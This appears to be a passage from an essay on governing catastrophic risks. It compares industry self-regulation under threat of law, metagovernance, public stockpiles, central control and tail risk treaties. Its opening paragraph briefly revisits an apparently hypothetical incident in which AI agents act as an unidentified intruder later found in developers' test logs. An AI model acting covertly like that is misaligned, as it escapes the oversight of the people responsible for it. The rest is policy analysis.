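If Hugging Face and OpenAI had both filed plans in June, Hugging Face might have committed to asking all large developers to search their test logs after finding an unidentified AI intruder, and OpenAI might have committed to completing such a search within a day. OpenAI could then have found its agents on 17 July instead of 20 July. Hugging Face might also have arranged beforehand to use an AI model that would not block requests to analyse the attack. But no plan would have helped in late May, because the people responsible for carrying it out did not realise there was anything to respond to.

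Mengesha anticipates several objections. If rival states will not share their plans, a registry can begin within one country or between two allies and grow if others find it useful. If plans contain sensitive details, the authority can restrict who sees them. Nobody can force a company to keep its word, but Mengesha would rather have an imperfect arrangement soon than a perfect one later, since people learn by practising. Mengesha also acknowledges that companies may file plans they cannot carry out, that regulated firms may capture the panel, and that a neat set of plans may make everyone feel safer than they are.

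The precedents are weaker than they look. The deadline in the health regulations did not produce early, full information from Wuhan. A shared scale does not guarantee prompt or accurate reports either. In 2011 Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 on the nuclear scale, then at 5, and took a month to raise it to 7, the highest level. Mengesha concedes that practice under the health regulations lags behind the formal commitments, and sees this as a reason to start early.

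Mengesha also relies on Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, arguing that cooperation collapsed because players were unsure how others would respond, and that a registry of plans could remedy this. But the players could see one another's pledges, and most still broke them when they did not know the threshold. Publishing plans may therefore do little to secure expensive precautions, such as delaying a model, where a company gains by breaking its word. It should work better for commitments that are easy to keep, such as providing a telephone number, using a shared form or searching the logs. The bond would also change the incentives for expensive promises, but a voluntary registry could not make a company post a bond.

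## When coordination needs authority or public capacity behind it

A government can make a company post a bond, which a voluntary registry cannot. Most people who think coordination falls short want to back it with authority or public capacity, but they disagree about what form this should take. Proposals include a state that can step in, a body that looks after the network, publicly owned equipment and even a world authority. A more cautious group would mainly repair existing institutions.

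### A government that can step in

Firms often negotiate rules among themselves knowing that a government could impose its own. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this bargaining "in the shadow of hierarchy". In *Games Real Actors Could Play* (1994), he looked to the structures surrounding negotiations to explain why the modern world has more coordination than markets, communities or commands can account for. Héritier and Lehmkuhl, in *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, describe the usual mechanism, in which legislators threaten an unwelcome law unless firms change their behaviour, and the firms judge how likely the law is.

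Suppose ten firms could each make their plants safer at a cost of 3, and parliament is considering a law that would cost each of them 10. Each firm that does nothing makes the law 10 percentage points more likely. All ten would be better off if they all acted, but a single firm that does nothing saves 3 and adds only 1 to its own expected cost, so each has reason to leave the work to the others. The threat is stronger if the government can single out firms that do nothing. A firm will then act if it sees more than a 30 per cent chance of having to pay 10 for doing nothing.

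Héritier and Sandra Eckert found that Europe's paper and PVC industries agreed to regulate themselves because they feared legislation. They also found that monitoring by campaign groups was not enough to make the industries keep their promises, and that at least a weak threat of legislation had to remain.

Each of America's nuclear operators faces a threat aimed at it individually. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that the operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the advice of a panel set up by President Carter. According to a document from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, every company operating a commercial reactor in the United States has been a member since INPO began.

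INPO's staff and engineers from other companies evaluate each plant and report in confidence. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, INPO can take an unresolved problem to the company's board, and its ratings affect the price and amount of the company's insurance. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority. INPO has also twice passed its assessment to the NRC, which then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown.

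Insurance gives the operators another reason to watch one another. Each owner had to carry $200 million of private cover, and after an accident at any plant every owner could owe up to $75.5 million per reactor (NRC, 1997). With about 110 reactors, total cover came to roughly $8.5 billion, most of it from companies whose plants had not had the accident. Safety also saves operators money directly. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* cites a 1998 MIT study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, and an estimate that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

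The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme began without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The industry's American trade association launched the programme in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code asked for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", which a firm could satisfy by using less office paper. Firms graded their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994), a report for an Australian research council, had already identified collective action problems in the scheme.

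King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using the toxic emissions reports that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. They used reports up to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. There were 130 members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated the normal emissions of a plant of a given size, then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

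Members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began, and their scores then improved more slowly. The gap of 0.045 a year was statistically significant but small, since yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, partly because few firms joined or left. After 1990, non-members sped up their yearly reductions in total emissions by about 11 percentage points, while members did so by only about 2.

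These results make it unlikely that the programme gave members a large advantage, though they do not show that it did harm. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look worse at the start. Some of the benefit may also have reached non-members, since the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Most importantly for catastrophic risk, the study measured routine pollution because serious accidents are too rare to compare, and a plant can reduce its routine emissions every year and still be capable of a disaster like Bhopal.

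Comparing the nuclear and chemical industries does not isolate the effect of the state because, as King and Lenox point out, nuclear power also had fewer companies and less competition. Its government regulator was what Joseph Rees, who studied INPO, called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from informed outsiders. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, later moved towards outside checks. By 2002 the industry had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a security programme that outsiders verified, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

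The strongest objection is that the state may be weaker than it looks. In *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), the campaign group Project on Government Oversight complained that the NRC had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that reactor operators said they had made. Héritier and Lehmkuhl expect government control to weaken as technology becomes more complex, which fits the offshore drilling regulator's trouble with BP. INPO's coverage depends on companies continuing to join, and E&E News reports that some developers of new reactors doubt they need INPO.

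Countries usually have no higher authority above them that can threaten to step in if they fail to coordinate. Börzel and Risse (2010) argue in *Governance without a state* that other pressures can replace this threat where a state is weak. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put similar pressure on countries to protect the ozone layer, but no treaty penalises a government that hides an outbreak.

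### Someone to look after the network

Willing members can also fail. The sociologist Bob Jessop regards failure as a routine result of governance, not an exception. Jessop (1999), in *The Governance of Complexity and the Complexity of Governance*, describes four dilemmas, which the imagined network of two hundred laboratories would meet in turn:

- Cooperation and competition: laboratories that compete for grants may betray a confidence, but members who value harmony too highly will stop criticising one another's mistakes.
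- Openness and closure: a network that admits everybody gets careless members with little commitment, while a selective one leaves the careless outside.
- Governability and flexibility: a standard accident form makes reports comparable, but may have no box for a new kind of accident.
- Accountability and efficiency: the public wants to know who decided what, but laboratories speak more freely in private.

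No set of rules removes these dilemmas, so somebody has to keep adjusting the rules. Jessop calls this metagovernance. The metagovernor sets ground rules, makes different networks compatible, supplies information, hears disputes and strengthens weak members. It might also replace a network with a market or a direct order when the network stops working. Jessop expects the state to do most of this, because no other body has the same ability to allocate resources or define property rights.

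Metagovernance takes fewer resources than taking over the work, and it deals with faults that no member has a reason to fix. Jessop accepts that the metagovernor can fail too, and argues that no final authority can stand above all the others, because that would bring back the hierarchy that fails in a complex society. The chapter offers no firm empirical evidence, so it is more useful for identifying what may go wrong than for judging how often metagovernance fixes it.

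International bodies use a milder version, which political scientists call orchestration. They enlist other organisations as willing partners by offering money, information or public approval, and try to influence firms and governments through them. Rhodes and Kemp count more than 800 WHO collaborating centres in 80 countries, which give WHO access to far more laboratory expertise than it could employ directly.

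An orchestrator depends on partners who want what it offers and has little influence over others. In 2006 and 2007 the international sharing of flu samples broke down after Indonesia objected that companies were using its samples to make vaccines it could not afford. WHO's members responded by making samples traceable and arranging stockpiles of vaccines and treatments for poorer countries, which gave countries with outbreaks a reason to share again. The UN Environment Programme, which coordinates the UN's environmental agreements, has had less success. Rhodes and Kemp judge that it has struggled to get the many treaty bodies to work together.

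### Equipment and staff in public hands

Partners may also need their capacity for themselves, as India needed its vaccine doses in 2021. Governments that own some delivery capacity avoid this problem. The case for ownership is strongest for capacity that markets do not supply between crises, though the best objection is that governments also fail to fund it then.

A stockpile gives a government time to limit the damage from a catastrophe. The US government distributed about 85 million N95 masks from its reserve during the 2009 flu pandemic and replaced few of them. By March 2020 it held roughly 12 million, though officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion. A government can avoid some of the cost of a stockpile by supplying hospitals from the oldest boxes. If masks last five years, it can hold up to five years of normal hospital use this way without waste, but it must throw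 away a fifth of any excess every year.

Inspectors help prevent the events that trigger catastrophes, but countries fund them unevenly, as the treaties on chemical and biological weapons show. Rhodes and Kemp report that the chemical weapons treaty has an organisation that carries out inspections, with about 500 staff and a budget of around €70 million a year. The biological weapons treaty had a support unit of three people and no inspections, because negotiations over them failed in the early 2000s. By 2023 the chemical inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. But they depend heavily on those declarations, and Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Inspecting for biological weapons would be harder still, since the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and companies fear that inspectors will expose trade secrets.

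A public testing laboratory frees the government from relying on a company's account of its own product, but it can also become a bottleneck. In February 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty coronavirus test kits, and federal rules kept most other laboratories from using their own tests until the end of the month. South Korea, which had quickly approved tests from private firms, was by then testing thousands of people a day. Governments should therefore have their own laboratories but let other laboratories test too.

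Emergency powers, such as those the Federal Reserve used to lend in 2008, are also a form of capacity. They allow governments and public bodies to act quickly, but they can be abused. In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date, though it withdrew that law in June. A time limit reduces the danger. When the EU gave the European Commission power to fill in the details of its securities laws, the European Parliament insisted that the power expire unless legislators renewed it.

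Governments may also have to pay for the damage. The nuclear operators' $8.5 billion was large for an insurance scheme, but in 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at about $190 billion. Tran notes that states often cover losses above the limits of private insurance, and argues that a catastrophe caused by AI could exceed the means of any one state. Pooling money among countries would help, but it would also raise the question, which Tran leaves open, of why taxpayers should cover risks that private companies take for profit.

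### Central control of the most dangerous things

If a single person could destroy a city with equipment from a hardware shop, neither stockpiles nor inspectors of declared sites would offer much protection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom built the best-known argument for global control on this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It runs as follows:

1. Research keeps producing inventions, and people cannot un-invent them. Bostrom compares it to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back.
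2. One of them might be a "black ball", an invention that would by default devastate the civilisation that made it. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people.
3. States cannot reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, no body can reliably solve global coordination problems, and a few people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
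4. While those three conditions last, a black ball makes devastation extremely likely.
5. Stopping research everywhere, or giving everybody good intentions, seems unworkable.
6. Protection would therefore require far better preventive policing, far better global governance, or both.

The fourth step is stronger than it may look. Suppose a million people could use such a weapon, and each has a one in a million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one attack that year is 63 per cent. To cut it to 1 per cent, authorities in every country would have to stop 99 of every 100 attempts. Bostrom imagines measures that might achieve this, including a device worn by everyone that sends sound and video to a monitoring centre. He presents this as a thought experiment, and does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball.

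The second step is the least certain. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, and protective inventions may arrive before a dangerous one. Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies relative to harmful ones. But the argument still matters even if the chance of a black ball is modest, because the harm would be very large.

A world authority with such powers could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this century of a disaster that central control would certainly prevent and nothing else could. If the authority had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of becoming a permanent tyranny, the chance over the century would be about 9.5 per cent. If the two outcomes were equally bad, creating the authority would gain almost nothing. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government would make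 lasting tyranny more likely, because people would have no freer country to compare it with or flee to. Even a benevolent authority's mistakes could harm everyone, whereas when many governments choose different policies, one mistake harms fewer people and the others can learn from it.

Such an authority also seems hard to establish. In 1946 the United States proposed an international body to own or control all dangerous atomic work, and offered to give up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each side would have had to trust the other during the transition. The countries most able to cause a catastrophe also tend to be the least willing to accept control.

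Narrow control is more realistic. Since the 1980s only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have had permission to keep smallpox virus, and WHO inspects both. This restricts almost no other research. But in 2014 staff found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom near Washington, and scientists in Canada later rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered commercially. Controlling stored samples works only while nobody can make the virus from scratch, so controls would eventually have to extend to the firms that sell DNA.

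### Repairing what exists

Rhodes and Kemp found in their 2019 survey that no institution has the job of foreseeing global catastrophes or coordinating the response to them. They mapped the treaties, organisations and expert networks for each hazard. Some of the gaps in these arrangements could be filled without a new global authority.

| Hazard | What existed in 2019 | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Good tracking and work on deflection | Preparation for an impact |
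| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of scientists and observatories | No organisation in charge, no common alert levels |
| Pandemics and biological weapons | WHO's outbreak rules, a ban on weapons | No weapons inspections, weak national health capacity |
| Nuclear war | Many agreements on testing, spread and arsenals | Preparation for the aftermath |
| Climate change | Treaties, funds and scientific panels | No response to tipping points |
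| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions | No binding rules for research or use |
| Advanced AI | Ethical principles and companies' own rules | No international law aimed at it |

The amount of governance does not closely match the danger. Rhodes and Kemp estimate that a super-volcanic eruption happens about once in 17,000 years and a globally catastrophic asteroid impact about once in several hundred thousand, yet eruptions have even less governance than asteroids. This is partly because people may be able to deflect an asteroid but cannot stop an eruption. That is a reason to spend less on preventing eruptions, but not to spend less on food reserves. Recent AI laws and the unfinished Pandemic Agreement have also changed some entries since 2019.

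Rhodes and Kemp give high priority to research on "tail risk treaties" for unlikely but extreme outcomes. They argue that climate institutions plan for average warming and could not set off a rapid response if a tipping point came close. Under a tail risk treaty, governments could agree beforehand which warning signs count and what each would do when they appeared. Bargaining would be easier while nobody knew who would suffer most. The treaty might also ease the problem of unknown thresholds, which caused players to fail in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, because everyone can observe an agreed measurement even though nobody knows exactly when an ice sheet's collapse becomes unavoidable.

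However, a country that ignored the agreed measurement would face no automatic penalty, and false alarms would be common. Suppose the chance of an approaching collapse is 0.5 per cent in any year, and that the warning system detects 90 per cent of real cases but goes off in 5 per cent of safe years. Only one alarm in twelve would be real. Governments would probably abandon a treaty that demanded drastic action after every alarm, so the first alarm should trigger cheap steps, such as closer monitoring and larger food reserves.

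In *The Forever Crisis*, Adam Day, who leads the UN University's policy research centre in Geneva, proposes redesigning institutions more generally so that they can keep changing. Dahl (2025), which has the same title, summarises the book. Day would first map how the actors in a system affect one another, then set goals that can shift, design a response that matches the problem's scale and speed, test whether it would survive shocks, and use the results in the next version. For the environment, Day would have a central body set a common direction for existing agreements without regulating anyone. For AI, Day expects rival powers to reject a global treaty and aims for "a critical mass, not central control", with enough states gathering around shared norms, supported by registers of incidents, assessments of future risks and a way to certify safe systems.

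Day's approach could start now with the countries that are willing, and the group can grow. But a critical mass of countries cannot solve a weakest-link problem, in which one country's failure endangers everyone, unless its members control something that the countries outside the group need. Adapting the rules over time can also discourage investment, because a company may not buy safety equipment if it expects the rules to change next year.

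### Which remedy for which failure

The five positions conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest, because they answer different failures.

| What goes wrong | Example | Remedy that fits | Stage it mostly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members gain by breaking their promises | Responsible Care before outside checks | A government or insurer that can penalise each one | Preventing the trigger |
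| Willing members have rules that clash or drive others away | Flu samples in 2006 and 2007 | Metagovernance or orchestration | Stopping the spread |
| Partners lack equipment or keep it for themselves | COVAX in 2021 | Publicly owned capacity | Limiting the damage |
| One hostile or careless actor is enough | Smallpox virus | Strict control of the particular material or technology | Preventing the trigger |
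| Rules ignore extreme cases or fall behind events | Climate tipping points | Tail risk treaties and adaptive institutions | All three |

A remedy will not work if it supplies authority when a public body lacks capacity, or the reverse. More legal authority over BP would not have given the US government engineers or underwater vehicles, and WHO could not have got into Wuhan by hiring more epidemiologists.
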